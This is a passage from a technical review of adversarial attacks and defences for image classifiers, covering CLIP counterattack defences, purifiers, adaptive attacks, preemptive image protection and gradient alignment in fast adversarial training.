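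Jiang and colleagues report a cosine similarity, but it compares counterattacks with one another. A lower value means the counterattacks are more varied, and lower values accompanied higher accuracy on many datasets. This fits their argument for diversity but doesn't show that the corrections oppose the attacks. In their t-SNE projections, the corrected embeddings lie closer to the clean ones, though such projections are only weak evidence.

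### Finding the way back in embedding space

Directional Bias-guided Defense works without constructing a corrected image. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered images by cropping, JPEG compression, blurring, adding noise and reducing the number of brightness levels, then observed how their CLIP embeddings changed. The embeddings of clean images scattered around the original embedding, while those of attacked images mostly moved in one direction. Liu and colleagues hypothesised that this shift runs opposite to the attack because each alteration partly destroys the perturbation.

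The defence makes 31 altered copies and keeps the 16 on which CLIP is most confident. If f₀ is the embedding of the incoming image and fᵢ that of a copy, the average shift is

d̄ = (1/16) Σ (fᵢ − f₀).

The defence then computes the average cosine between d̄ and the individual shifts. If this exceeds 0.8, the defence treats the image as attacked and classifies f₀ + 2.5d̄, which lies well beyond the average of the copies. Otherwise it classifies that average, f₀ + d̄.

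They tested the hypothesis directly by measuring the cosine between d̄ and the direction from the attacked image's embedding to the clean image's embedding. The average cosine on each of five datasets was between 0.94 and 0.96. This is the embedding-space counterpart of the reversal cosine. It does not measure the angle between pixel changes, because the method adds no single correction to the image.

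Part of that high cosine may come from geometry that isn't specific to the image, because both directions start at the attacked embedding. If the embeddings of ordinary images form a cluster of radius r and the attack has moved one of them to a distance 3r from the cluster's centre, the directions from there to two unrelated members would typically have a cosine of 0.9. The direction to the average embedding of the true class had a similar cosine with d̄, 0.89 to 0.93. Comparing d̄ with the directions to the clean embeddings of *other* images, or to the averages of wrong classes, would show how much of the alignment comes from this geometry, but Liu and colleagues report neither comparison.

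At least some of the shift is towards the image's correct class. Against 100-step attacks of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, the defence restored 97.7 per cent of the labels. A shift towards the centre of all images would be unlikely to do that with 1,000 classes. The direction also doesn't depend on one kind of alteration. In tests across 15 datasets, each of the five kinds alone gave a robust accuracy of 82 to 91 per cent when the defence extended the shift. With all five kinds but no extension, accuracy was only 34.8 per cent, because the alterations move the embedding in the right direction but not far enough.

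On ten datasets, the defended version of CLIP labelled 93.8 per cent of attacked images correctly, while the original CLIP labelled only 67.9 per cent of clean images correctly. This happened because each attack used the true label and pushed the embedding away from that class, even when CLIP had already misclassified the clean image. Reversing the push and continuing past the starting point then moves the embedding towards the true class. Among images that CLIP originally got wrong, the defence labelled 85 to 96 per cent correctly after an attack, which it can't have done by restoring the clean embeddings, because CLIP misclassifies those.

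Liu and colleagues tested this by generating attacks from CLIP's own predictions instead of the true labels. Accuracy on six datasets was 66.8 per cent, just below the 67.5 per cent for clean images. The 66.8 per cent is the more realistic figure for this type of attack, because an attacker who wants an error has no need to alter an image CLIP already misclassifies.

### What purifiers add and remove

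A mean filter replaces each pixel value with the average of its neighbourhood, and a Gaussian filter gives nearer neighbours more weight. JPEG compression splits the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, so weak ones disappear. In diffusion purification, the added noise masks the attack, and the network that removes the noise fills in plausible detail, which may not match the original.

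A purifier can remove most of an attack and still have a low reversal cosine. For a linear filter H, the correction is

δ' = −(I − H)δ − (I − H)x,

where I leaves an image unchanged. The first term is the part of the attack that the filter removes, and the second is the image detail that it removes at the same time.

Suppose an attack moves every pixel value up or down by four brightness levels, with independent signs, and a mean filter then averages over 5-by-5 windows. Averaging leaves a fifth of the attack's length. If the filter also removes image detail with a typical size of 12 levels, most of the correction is lost detail. The correction's reversal cosine is about 0.30, and the filtered image is three times as far from the original as the attacked image was.

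A learned purifier can try to avoid this loss by estimating the attack itself. FaceGuard, from 2020, trains three networks together for face recognition. A generator adds varied perturbations to a face to stop a face matcher from recognising the person, a detector learns to spot them, and a purifier learns to remove them. Deb and colleagues call the generator's output a perturbation mask. They report an average cosine of 0.52 between this mask and the purifier's. Since the purifier subtracts its mask, this is also the reversal cosine, and it corresponds to an angle of 59 degrees.

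This cosine is far above what random directions would give. Even for a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 30,000 values, the cosines of random directions have a standard deviation of only 0.006. But a correction with this cosine leaves at least 85 per cent of the attack's length in place. The training helps to explain why so much remains, because it rewards the purifier when the matcher's features for the purified face agree with those for the real one. As with CLIP's embeddings, many different pixel changes could satisfy that condition.

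A single average is also hard to interpret for attacks as varied as those in the study. FGSM and PGD alter the whole picture, two others concentrate on the eyes, nose and mouth, and another warps the shape of the face. Across six attacks, the matcher accepted 34.3 per cent of genuine pairs without FaceGuard and 77.5 per cent with it, at a setting that wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of pairs of different people. The matcher accepted 99.8 per cent of genuine pairs when there was no attack, so FaceGuard reversed about two thirds of the drop.

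### What the sensitivity maps show

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the July 2026 study that found purifiers rarely reverse perturbations, mapped how a purifier's output responds to random noise, rather than measuring a cosine with an attack. The mapping needs only inputs and outputs, so it works for JPEG compression, whose rounding has no useful gradient, and for diffusion purifiers, whose output varies from run to run.

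To make a map, the researchers purify a clean image ten times and average the results to get a baseline. They then add 16/255 to each pixel value or subtract it, at random, and again average ten purified versions. The difference from the baseline is the response. After repeating this with five noise patterns, they give each pixel value one of three labels:

- *Purified*: the response is at most 2/255 for every pattern.
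- *Smooth*: the response is larger than that for every pattern and always has the same sign, although the added noise had both signs.
- *Sensitive*: everything else.

Many locations in the maps were smooth and fewer were purified. The study concludes that purifiers usually suppress perturbations or redirect them into consistent shifts instead of restoring the original image.

The maps give some support to this conclusion, but they measure dependence on noise, not the direction of a correction. A purifier that perfectly restored every image and one that turned every image into the same grey rectangle would both produce a map labelled "purified" everywhere, because the baseline is the purified clean image, not the clean image itself. Random noise may also provoke a different response than an attack does, since an attack has a structure that the classifier is sensitive to.

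With random purifiers, the shared baseline can also make locations count as smooth by chance. If a purifier's average output does not depend on the added noise but varies between runs, all five responses have the same sign whenever the baseline is the highest or lowest of the six averages, which happens a third of the time. Up to 31 per cent of locations would then count as smooth if the variation were large enough to exceed the threshold. Independent baselines for the five patterns would reduce this to about 6 per cent. The smooth areas may well be real, but maps from repeated runs on unchanged images would show how many to expect from randomness alone.

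The study also found a positive cosine between the maps of every pair of purifiers, so purifiers as different as a blur and a diffusion model leave some of the same locations open to attack.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Xing and colleagues described an attack on their own counterattack that approximates the defender's search with a single gradient step and differentiates through it, but they reported no results for it. Jiang and colleagues tested against PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack but reported no attack on the complete defence. Their gains, like those in the original counterattack paper, were therefore measured against an attacker who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the correction. Similarly, FaceGuard's six test attacks aimed to fool the face matcher.

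Liu and colleagues attacked their own defence using BPDA and averaging gradients over repeated runs. On a dataset of everyday objects, robust accuracy fell to 50.8 per cent on one version of CLIP for changes of up to 1/255, and to 1.3 per cent on another for changes of up to 4/255. Ordinary attacks of up to 4/255 had left robust accuracy at 99.4 per cent.

The attack succeeded mostly by making the defence cause errors. Without the defence, CLIP labelled 81 per cent of these images correctly. The altered copies still shifted in a common direction, but this direction now led away from the true class, and the defence extended the shift.

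Liu and colleagues point out that 81 per cent of these images still scored above the threshold for suspicion, so a detector could catch them. However, the attack they describe maximised the error without trying to lower that score, as an attacker who also wanted to avoid detection would.

Purifiers also performed badly, even against attackers with incomplete knowledge. The sensitivity-map study optimised attacks through a substitute purifier, a simple diffusion model with three denoising steps, then tested the attacked images on eight other purifiers without querying them or using their gradients. It used only images that the classifier labelled correctly without a purifier. The table gives the percentage that the classifier got wrong after attack and purification, with attacks limited to 4/255. The BPDA attacks used the same substitute purifier, but with BPDA's usual approximate gradients.

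| Purifier | Clean images | Ordinary PGD | BPDA | Attack through the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
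| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

The attack through the substitute raised the average error over the eight purifiers to 79.5 per cent, and at a limit of 8/255 every purifier failed on at least 97 per cent of images. An attacker with full access to a particular purifier could presumably do at least as well. Ordinary PGD raised the error rate by less than two points for three of the five diffusion purifiers, so a test with PGD alone would make those three seem to cancel the attack almost completely.

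BPDA was much weaker against most of the diffusion purifiers. BPDA assumes that purification leaves an image unchanged, and the study attributes the weakness to the large, structured changes that these purifiers make even to clean images. A diffusion purifier may therefore withstand BPDA because the attack's gradients are poor.

The choice of substitute also mattered. Attacks made through a mean filter fooled the mean-filtered classifier every time but succeeded against DiffPure in only 7.4 per cent of cases. According to the study, a weak purifier leaves many locations open to attack, and the attack relies on some that a stronger purifier would clean up.

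Attacks optimised through a purifier tend to use perturbations that the purifier doesn't remove. For a blur, these are broad, smooth patches. If δ is smooth, Hδ is almost equal to δ, so the correction contains hardly anything that opposes the attack. A purifier's reversal cosine can therefore be much lower for these attacks than for ordinary ones.

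## Do different attacks share directions, and can protection be aimed in advance?

A preemptive perturbation has to oppose whatever attack comes later, but the defender may not know the attack method or the network the attacker will target. A single perturbation can oppose many possible attacks only if those attacks share some direction.

A short calculation shows how much they need to share. Suppose that k attack perturbations for one image are equally long and that every pair has a cosine of c. The direction that opposes them all equally well is the reverse of their average, and its reversal cosine with each attack is

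√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k).

Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular attacks for each CIFAR-10 image. The pairwise cosine c is then 0, and the best protective direction has a reversal cosine of only 0.14 with each attack. As the number of attacks grows, the best reversal cosine approaches √c, which is 0.45 when c is 0.2 and 0.71 when c is 0.5.

Even a modest overlap between attacks can be useful for protection if the shared component carries the image across the decision boundary. If several attacks each have a cosine of 0.45 with the boundary's normal and are otherwise unrelated, any two of them have a cosine of about 0.2. Moving the image away from that boundary hinders them all, because each must then push the image further along the normal. This move doesn't hinder an attack that crosses a different boundary in a direction perpendicular to that normal.

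### How similar are the perturbations from different attacks?

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compares the untargeted perturbations that different attack algorithms produce for the same ImageNet photograph, using 200 photographs from 20 classes. The comparison probably covers BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, because the study ran its two search-based attacks on at most 40 photographs.

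They computed the cosines only over the pixels inside the outline of the labelled object, a step they call contour extraction. In the simplest setting, each algorithm attacked a single ResNet-50. In the other two settings, each algorithm attacked 270 networks separately, and the resulting perturbations were averaged before the algorithms were compared.

| Setting | Perturbations averaged per image | Cosine between algorithms |
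|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| 270 networks | 270 | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| 270 networks, with ten noisy copies of the image for each | 2,700 | 0.43 to 0.64 |

All these values are far above chance, which would give a standard deviation of about 0.004 over half the pixels of a 224×224 colour image. But the first row is the one that corresponds to an ordinary attack on one network. If many attacks overlapped as much as in that row, the best single protective direction would have a reversal cosine of roughly 0.36 to 0.56 with each of them.

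Menn and colleagues attribute the increase to a common pattern beneath the noise. After averaging, the perturbations looked like faint negatives of the object in the photograph. Twelve people judged each set of averaged BIM perturbations and identified the object's class from a list of 20 with an average accuracy of 80.7 per cent. The researchers didn't clip the attacked images to the valid brightness range, because clipping alone makes a perturbation resemble the photograph.

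Independent noise can't fully explain the low cosines on one network. If it did, a cosine of 0.2 would rise to about 0.99 after averaging over 270 networks, but the highest value without added noise was 0.58. Either the algorithms also differ systematically, or much of their overlap on ResNet-50 came from that network's own gradients and disappeared in the average. For BIM, averaging may also restore some of the size information lost by taking signs, since pixels that matter to most networks keep a large average while the others cancel out.

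The common pattern lowers classifiers' accuracy. Menn and colleagues scaled the BIM perturbations to 0.02 per pixel value, added them to the photographs, and tested three networks that they hadn't used to make the perturbations. Perturbations from ResNet-50 alone reduced average accuracy from about 81 per cent to 63.3 per cent, and the averaged perturbations reduced it to 13.2 per cent.

Restricting the comparison to the object probably raises the cosines, because perturbations from different algorithms are likely to be more similar at the pixels that matter most. When the researchers applied only the part of an averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32 and 37 per cent, depending on the algorithm. The part outside the outline left accuracy at 61 to 69 per cent, although it covered a larger area.

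Attacks agreed much more closely in toy networks. In Stevinson and colleagues' superposition experiments with 90 classes, PGD and SPSA perturbations were both close enough to the predicted direction that the cosine between them must be at least 0.61. These toy networks had one dominant direction for each pair of classes, which real image classifiers may lack.

### An attack that hasn't chosen a class

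The wrong class an attack moves toward can affect its direction as much as the algorithm does. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) studies SimBA, the query attack that tries small steps in random directions. Its untargeted version keeps any step that lowers the probability of the true class, whichever wrong class gains. Tariolle and Yger argue that the perturbation therefore drifts between wrong classes, which wastes queries.

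To measure the drift, they ran an untargeted attack, noted which wrong class it eventually reached, and then ran a targeted attack towards that class. They used the perturbation from the targeted attack as the reference direction.

On 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the untargeted perturbations had a mean cosine of 0.174 with the reference after 500 iterations, an angle of about 80 degrees. A modified attack chose the leading wrong class after about seven iterations on average and then targeted it. Its perturbations had a mean cosine of 0.865 with the reference, or about 30 degrees.

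The value of 0.865 is high partly because the two attacks being compared are similar. After the switch, the modified attack and the reference attack use the same algorithm with the same kind of goal, often for the same class. If the runs also shared a random seed, as in the paper's main experiments, they tried their steps in the same order. This result is therefore not evidence that independently designed attacks converge on one direction.

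The low value must be qualified in a similar way, because many of the untargeted attacks were unfinished. Even with 10,000 iterations, untargeted SimBA fooled this network on only 43 per cent of photographs. The cosines also varied widely, with a standard deviation (0.189) larger than their mean.

Committing to a class raised SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 43 to 70 per cent, the same rate as when the attack was given the reference class from the start. Aiming at a random wrong class lowered the rate to 14 per cent. But on two adversarially trained networks, committing to a class made no significant difference.

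The wrong class that an attack settled on was often predictable in advance. The modified version of SimBA always settled on the wrong class that the network had ranked highest for the clean photograph, and the modified version of Square Attack did so in 64 per cent of cases. A defender could therefore concentrate a protective change on the boundary with that class, though an attacker who knew this could target a different class.

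### Moving an image before anyone attacks it

*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) protects an image while someone is storing or transmitting it, after the classifier has been deployed but before it classifies that image. The method assumes that the attacker receives only the protected version, and it has no effect on an attacker who has the unprotected original or supplies a different picture.

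*Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) formally defines the idea. A classifier's robust region for a limit ε is the set of images whose predicted label no attack within ε can change. An original image is preemptively robust if the defender can find an image close enough to it that has the right label and lies in the robust region.

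For the four-pixel classifier, an attack of 0.1 per pixel can lower the score by up to 0.6, so a panda is in the robust region if its score is above 0.6. The original panda scores 0.3, so it is outside the region. Adding (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) raises its score to 0.9. The strongest attack then lowers the score only to 0.3, and the image is still classified as a panda.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Preemption*, developed a faster way to find such a change. They later revised the method and renamed it Minimal Sufficient Preemptive Defense. It uses three networks. A labelling classifier predicts the label of the clean image, and the defender's model supplies the gradients for the protective change. The third network, the target, eventually classifies the image, and the defender may know nothing about it.

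The revised method takes two steps. The forward step changes the image to lower the defender's model's loss for the predicted label. The backward step finds an adversarial example x_adv near the current image x and reflects it through x:

x_new = x + (x − x_adv) = 2x − x_adv.

If the attack would have darkened a pixel, the backward step brightens it by the same amount. For both steps, the method averages gradients over 20 randomly altered copies of the image and keeps each pixel value within a set limit of its original, usually 8/255.

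Wang and colleagues argue that the forward step lowers the loss quickly but fits the defender's model too closely, while the backward step covers more directions, so its effect carries over better to other networks. They report that combining the two works better than using either kind of step alone.

But the difference disappears if the search for x_adv takes only one gradient step. An FGSM attack gives x_adv = x + α sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size. Its reflection is x − α sign(g), which is the forward step. In the four-pixel example, reflecting the FGSM attack also gives the protected panda above.

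The revised method uses single-step gradients in both stages so, apart from the randomness, it amounts to two consecutive steps down the loss. The paper's results agree with this. With averaged gradients, a forward step alone and a backward step alone both gave 86.5 per cent robust accuracy and 95.2 per cent clean accuracy. The two-step method gave 88.1 and 95.9 per cent. The forward and backward operations would differ if the search took several steps, because the gradient can change direction as the image changes.

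### How much protection does it give?

The main target on CIFAR-10 was WideResNet-94-16, an adversarially trained network. The following robust accuracies are for PGD attacks on the target, with the protective change always limited to 8/255:

| Attack limit | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 92.8% |
| 8/255 | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| 16/255 | 38.0% | 60.3% |

If the networks were linear and the defender's gradient matched the target's, a protective change of 8/255 would cancel an attack of 8/255. Robust accuracy would then equal the unprotected clean accuracy of 93.9 per cent. Against an attack of 16/255, it would be 77.1 per cent, because half the attack would only undo the protection.

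The measured gains are smaller. Protected images attacked at 8/255 did about as well as unprotected images attacked at 4/255, and interpolating between the table's rows gives a similar result for the largest attack. The protective change therefore offsets an attack about half its size.

The earlier version of the method also improved results on larger images and against other attacks. Under AutoAttack, it raised robust accuracy from 74.6 to 86.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 67.0 to 77.1 per cent on ImageNet. Moon and colleagues' method reached 81.4 and 71.5 per cent in the same tests, but took 28 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.04 seconds for the earlier version.

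The defender achieved these gains by moving the images to places where attacks are harder. The target's weights and decision boundary stayed the same, so the target itself did not become more robust. Unlike in a correction applied after an attack, the defender predicts the label before an attacker has had a chance to change it.

### Does gradient alignment explain the protection?

Protection computed on one network can help another only if a change that lowers the first network's loss also lowers the second's. Wang and colleagues measured this using the cosine between the input gradients of a target model and each of five defender models. The cosine was 0.005 for a non-robust defender model, well within the range expected by chance for CIFAR-10, and 0.49 for the best robust one. Higher cosines went with higher clean and robust accuracy.

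One adversarially trained target had a robust accuracy of 60.2 per cent without protection. When the defender used either of two non-robust models, this rose only to 61.0 and 61.2 per cent, while the usual adversarially trained model raised it to 78.7 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also derive a formula in which the protective effect grows with the *square* of the gradient cosine, but the derivation counts the angle twice. It first projects the protective change onto the target's gradient, which already accounts for the angle, and then multiplies by the cosine again. To first order, a change of length L along the defender's gradient lowers the target's loss by

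L ‖g‖ cos θ,

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.49, the effect is about half that of an equally long change along the target's own gradient, not a quarter.

With only five defender's models and one target, the results can show only a correlation, and much of it may come from the contrast between robust and non-robust networks. Adversarial training changes a network's gradients in many ways besides their alignment with another network's. Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the protection and the size, architecture or robustness of the defender's model, and they still recommend choosing a model by trial.

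They also attribute individual failures to poor alignment because the target's loss was higher on the images where protection failed. But a high loss could have other causes, such as an ambiguous image or a wrong predicted label. A more direct test would compare the gradient cosines of protected images that survived an attack with those of protected images that didn't, and it would use thousands of images instead of five networks.

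*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the success of attacks transferred between networks was related to particular architectures rather than to the networks' similarity scores. A correlation across a few networks can therefore reflect which networks the researchers chose.

An experiment that deliberately changed the alignment provides stronger evidence. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, trained a network alongside a fixed reference network of similar architecture. They added the cosine between the two networks' input gradients to the training loss to make the gradients closer to perpendicular. For one CIFAR-10 network, this improved robustness to transferred attacks by 36.7 per cent for FGSM and 67.8 per cent for PGD, when the attacks changed each pixel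 value by up to 0.05.

This supports the view that aligned gradients help perturbations transfer, though the extra training may also have changed the network in other ways. The experiment tested attacks, but by the same reasoning, a network that resists attacks computed on a reference network should also gain little from protective changes computed on the same reference.

Even perfectly aligned gradients don't guarantee effective protection. Wang and colleagues protected images for non-robust classifiers using the target classifier as the defender's model, so the defender and attacker had identical gradients. Robust accuracy rose only from 0.0 to 0.6 per cent for WideResNet-28-10 and from 2.5 to 4.3 per cent for ResNet-56. By contrast, in a linear two-class model, a protective change as large as the attack would have protected nearly every correctly labelled image.

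They suggest that a non-robust network has so many attack directions that one protective pattern can cover only a few. This fits the perpendicular attacks that Paiton and colleagues found. Adversarial training increased the perturbation needed to succeed in those directions, which may leave fewer directions where a small perturbation works and that a defender must cover.

### Opposing attacks or reinforcing a label?

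The protective change depends on a predicted label, so it may work by pushing the image further into that class instead of opposing particular attacks. Clean accuracy on WideResNet-94-16 rose from 93.9 to 95.9 per cent, which is good evidence that the change reinforces the label. Although the change adds no new information about what the picture shows, it carries the prediction of a labelling classifier that was probably right about some images the target classifier got wrong.

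In one test of the 2024 version, Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a less accurate labelling classifier. Protection then lowered clean accuracy from 93.5 to 91.3 per cent, because it moved some images towards the wrong label.

In a linear two-class model, reinforcing the right label is the same as opposing an attack. The two can differ in a curved network, where a small step may make the classifier very confident even though a small attack can still change the predicted class. This seems to happen in the non-robust targets. When WideResNet-28-10 was both the target and the defender's model, its clean accuracy rose from 94.8 to 95.8 per cent, but it still misclassified almost every protected image under attack.

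The gains on adversarially trained targets are compatible with both explanations. Measuring the angle between the protective change and a later attack on the protected image would help distinguish them. The 2024 version compares pictures of protective changes with pictures of AutoAttack perturbations and concludes that protection succeeds more often when the two look alike. This is weak evidence, because a change that opposes an attack should look like the attack's photographic negative.

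### Undoing the protection

An attacker who knows the defender's model can largely remove the protection. Wang and colleagues devised this attack to test their own method. The attacker doesn't have the original image x, only the protected image x + δ₁, but can apply the same protection a second time. If the second protective change δ₂ is nearly the same as the first, subtracting it from the protected image almost recovers the original:

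x + δ₁ − δ₂ ≈ x.

In their test, protection raised robust accuracy from 74.0 to 86.3 per cent. After the attacker undid the protection, robust accuracy fell to 76.2 per cent, losing about four fifths of the gain. Someone with the defender's model and settings can therefore recover the direction of the protective change from the protected image. The random alterations to the image prevent the attacker's change from exactly matching the defender's, which may explain why a small gain remained.

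Clean accuracy provides a second check. In the test with the less accurate labelling classifier, undoing the protection with the right model raised clean accuracy from 91.3 to 93.4 per cent, close to the original 93.5. JPEG compression and the purifier DiffPure distorted the images further instead of restoring them, and both lowered clean accuracy to 90.5 per cent. Using a different defender's model did the same, lowering it to 90.6 per cent.

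The attacker needs a close match, because the break-even length for corrections applies here too. If δ₁ and δ₂ are equally long, subtracting δ₂ brings the image closer to the original only if their cosine is above 0.5. Wang and colleagues say that an attacker with the right architecture but different weights would achieve partial cancellation. If the cosine were 0.5 or less, however, the attacker would have to subtract less than all of δ₂ to get any improvement.

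*Fast Preemption* quotes Claude Shannon's advice to assume that an enemy will know the system, but then calls it unrealistic for an attacker to know the defender's model fully. In the revision, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many suitable robust models are public. An attacker could try several of them, although finding the exact weights and settings might take many attempts. They suggest that defenders train a private model, which would make the protection depend on keeping that model secret.

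An attacker may not need to undo the protection. If removing it shifts pixel values by up to 8/255 and the attack then adds another 8/255, the final image can differ from the protected one by 16/255. A direct PGD attack of that size, made without knowledge of the defender's model, reduced the accuracy of WideResNet-94-16 on protected images to 60.3 per cent. Undoing the protection first has the advantage of keeping the final image closer to the original.

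## What can a measured angle establish about robustness?

A classifier can be robust or fragile whatever the angle between an attack and its correction. Linear classifiers are enough to prove this.

Let u be a unit vector, and let a classifier label each image x by the sign of u · x. Let u · x equal m for every image in one class and −m for every image in the other. The smallest attack on an image in the first class moves it slightly more than m along −u, and the gradient correction moves it back along u. The reversal cosine is 1 for any positive m, because the formula divides by the attack's length. Robust accuracy, however, depends only on how m compares with the limit on the attack's size. With an L2 limit of 0.1, robust accuracy is 100 per cent if m is 1 and 0 per cent if m is 0.01.

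The cosine can also change with the attack while the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images computes its score by summing all 3,072 pixel values and adding a constant, and an image has a score of 0.5. To bring the image to the decision boundary, where the score is 0, a full-gradient attack lowers every value by 0.00016, while a single-value attack lowers one value by 0.5. The correction raises all the values equally in both cases, so its reversal cosine is 1 for the full-gradient attack and 1/√3,072, or 0.018, for the single-value attack.

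An attacker who changes 768 values equally gets a cosine of 0.5, but the classifier's robustness does not change. The single-pixel attack is 55 times as long as the full-gradient attack in L2 length, but the two are equally long by total absolute change, so whether the single-pixel attack is inefficient depends on the norm.

### Which conclusions can an angle support?

| Conclusion | Can an angle support it? | Reason |
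|---|---|---|
| The classifier is nearly linear around an image | Yes, if gradients at many nearby points align | In a linear region the gradient points the same way everywhere |
| An attack is close to the shortest one | Partly | The shortest L2 attack meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, but a longer attack that reaches another boundary can do so too |
| Two networks share gradient directions | Yes, for the inputs tested | The cosine compares these directions without needing any distance |
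| The classifier has a certain worst-case accuracy | No | Worst-case accuracy depends on the distance to the boundary in every direction, and a cosine leaves out distance and describes one perturbation |
| A defence resists an adaptive attack | No | An adaptive attacker chooses a new perturbation, which may have a different angle |

A high reversal cosine is evidence that a region is linear, but a low one doesn't show that the region is curved. The single-pixel attack has a cosine of 0.018 even in a classifier that is exactly linear.

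Comparisons between networks also depend on the attack. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) compares perturbations made on four image classifiers. Its attack smooths out fluctuations from step to step, and its perturbations were generally more alike across networks than those of other attacks. The networks were the same for every attack, so part of that similarity came from the attack. Comparing the networks' raw gradients at the same inputs avoids this problem.

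Even a correction that reverses much of an attack and restores most labels does not show that a defence would resist an adaptive attacker. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels. This raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 90.5 to 95.6 per cent. AutoAttack, which could alter the inserted pixels, then reduced accuracy to zero. Resetting the inserted pixels to their constants restored accuracy to 86.3 per cent.

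If the insertions double the height and width of an image, three quarters of its pixels are inserted. For an attack that changes every value by the same amount, the reset would have a reversal cosine of √0.75, or about 0.87, and would halve the attack's length. But the attacker in this test didn't take the reset into account. An attacker who did would change only the original pixels. That would probably work, since AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images to 0.01 per cent. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a way to study the shape of the loss and don't claim it is an unbeatable defence.

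### Which attacks enter the average?

A reversal cosine is defined only when there is an attack to reverse, so Morimoto and colleagues counted only successful attacks on correctly labelled images. This is reasonable for studying corrections, but excluding failed attacks removes the information that matters most for robustness.

Suppose attacks within a fixed limit succeed on 95 per cent of images for one network and 5 per cent for another, and successful attacks on both have a mean cosine of 0.8. The cosine doesn't distinguish the two networks, although collecting 1,000 successes takes about 1,050 attempts on the fragile network and 20,000 on the robust one. For the robust network, the mean also describes only the most vulnerable images.

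When an attack without a size limit fails, its search has usually stopped too early. Different attacks may fail on different images, so their mean cosines may describe different samples. An unfinished search can also be counted as a success, which probably happened with the very long HopSkipJump perturbations on ImageNet. The averages also exclude images that the classifier got wrong before any attack, although a deployed system will receive some. Perfectly undoing an attack on one of these images only restores the original mistake.

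A mean cosine also doesn't show whether the individual cosines have the same sign. If the cosines that Tariolle and Yger measured for untargeted SimBA were roughly normally distributed, nearly one in five would be negative.

### Gradient alignment in fast adversarial training

An angle measured during a single training run can reveal that the network is losing its robustness. Adversarial training usually generates its attacked images with several PGD steps, which is slow. Fast adversarial training often uses one FGSM step instead, but sometimes robust accuracy abruptly collapses to nearly zero while clean accuracy stays high. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls it the central obstacle for fast adversarial training methods.

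Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, linked the collapse to a quantity they named gradient alignment:

E[cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))].

Here η changes each pixel value by a random amount up to the attack limit. The cosine compares the input gradients at two nearby points and involves no correction. It is 1 if the loss is linear around the image and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

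If the gradient is constant within the perturbation limit, one FGSM step finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. If the gradient turns sharply, the step may end where the loss is low. Training then makes the network resistant to FGSM but not to stronger attacks.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 to 0.0 per cent, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

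The timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, but they also changed the alignment deliberately. Their method, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards aligned gradients, and it prevented the collapse even at larger limits.

The length of the perturbations also mattered. Starting FGSM from a random point had helped in earlier work, and they argued that this was because it made the perturbations shorter on average. With early stopping, ordinary FGSM with a step of 8/255 gave 36.4 per cent robust accuracy, and FGSM with a random start gave 45.6 per cent. Shortening the step to 7/255 without a random start gave 45.4 per cent.

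*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) later qualified the link. As in earlier work, keeping the loss nearly linear prevented the collapse, but a drop in linearity didn't always cause one. In the study's much smaller network, robustness fell and then recovered while local linearity stayed near zero.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting by saving a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the cosine between the training attack and a ten-step PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, accuracy under PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, and clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. A running average of the same weights kept a cosine of at least 0.75 and a robust accuracy of at least 44 per cent throughout.

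In finer measurements on three runs, the cosine also gave a short warning, declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. None of the statistics that Pan measured once per epoch gave a consistent warning. Even so, the remedy in the same paper relies on measured robustness rather than the cosine. It resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value.

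### Why the same cosine means different things in different networks

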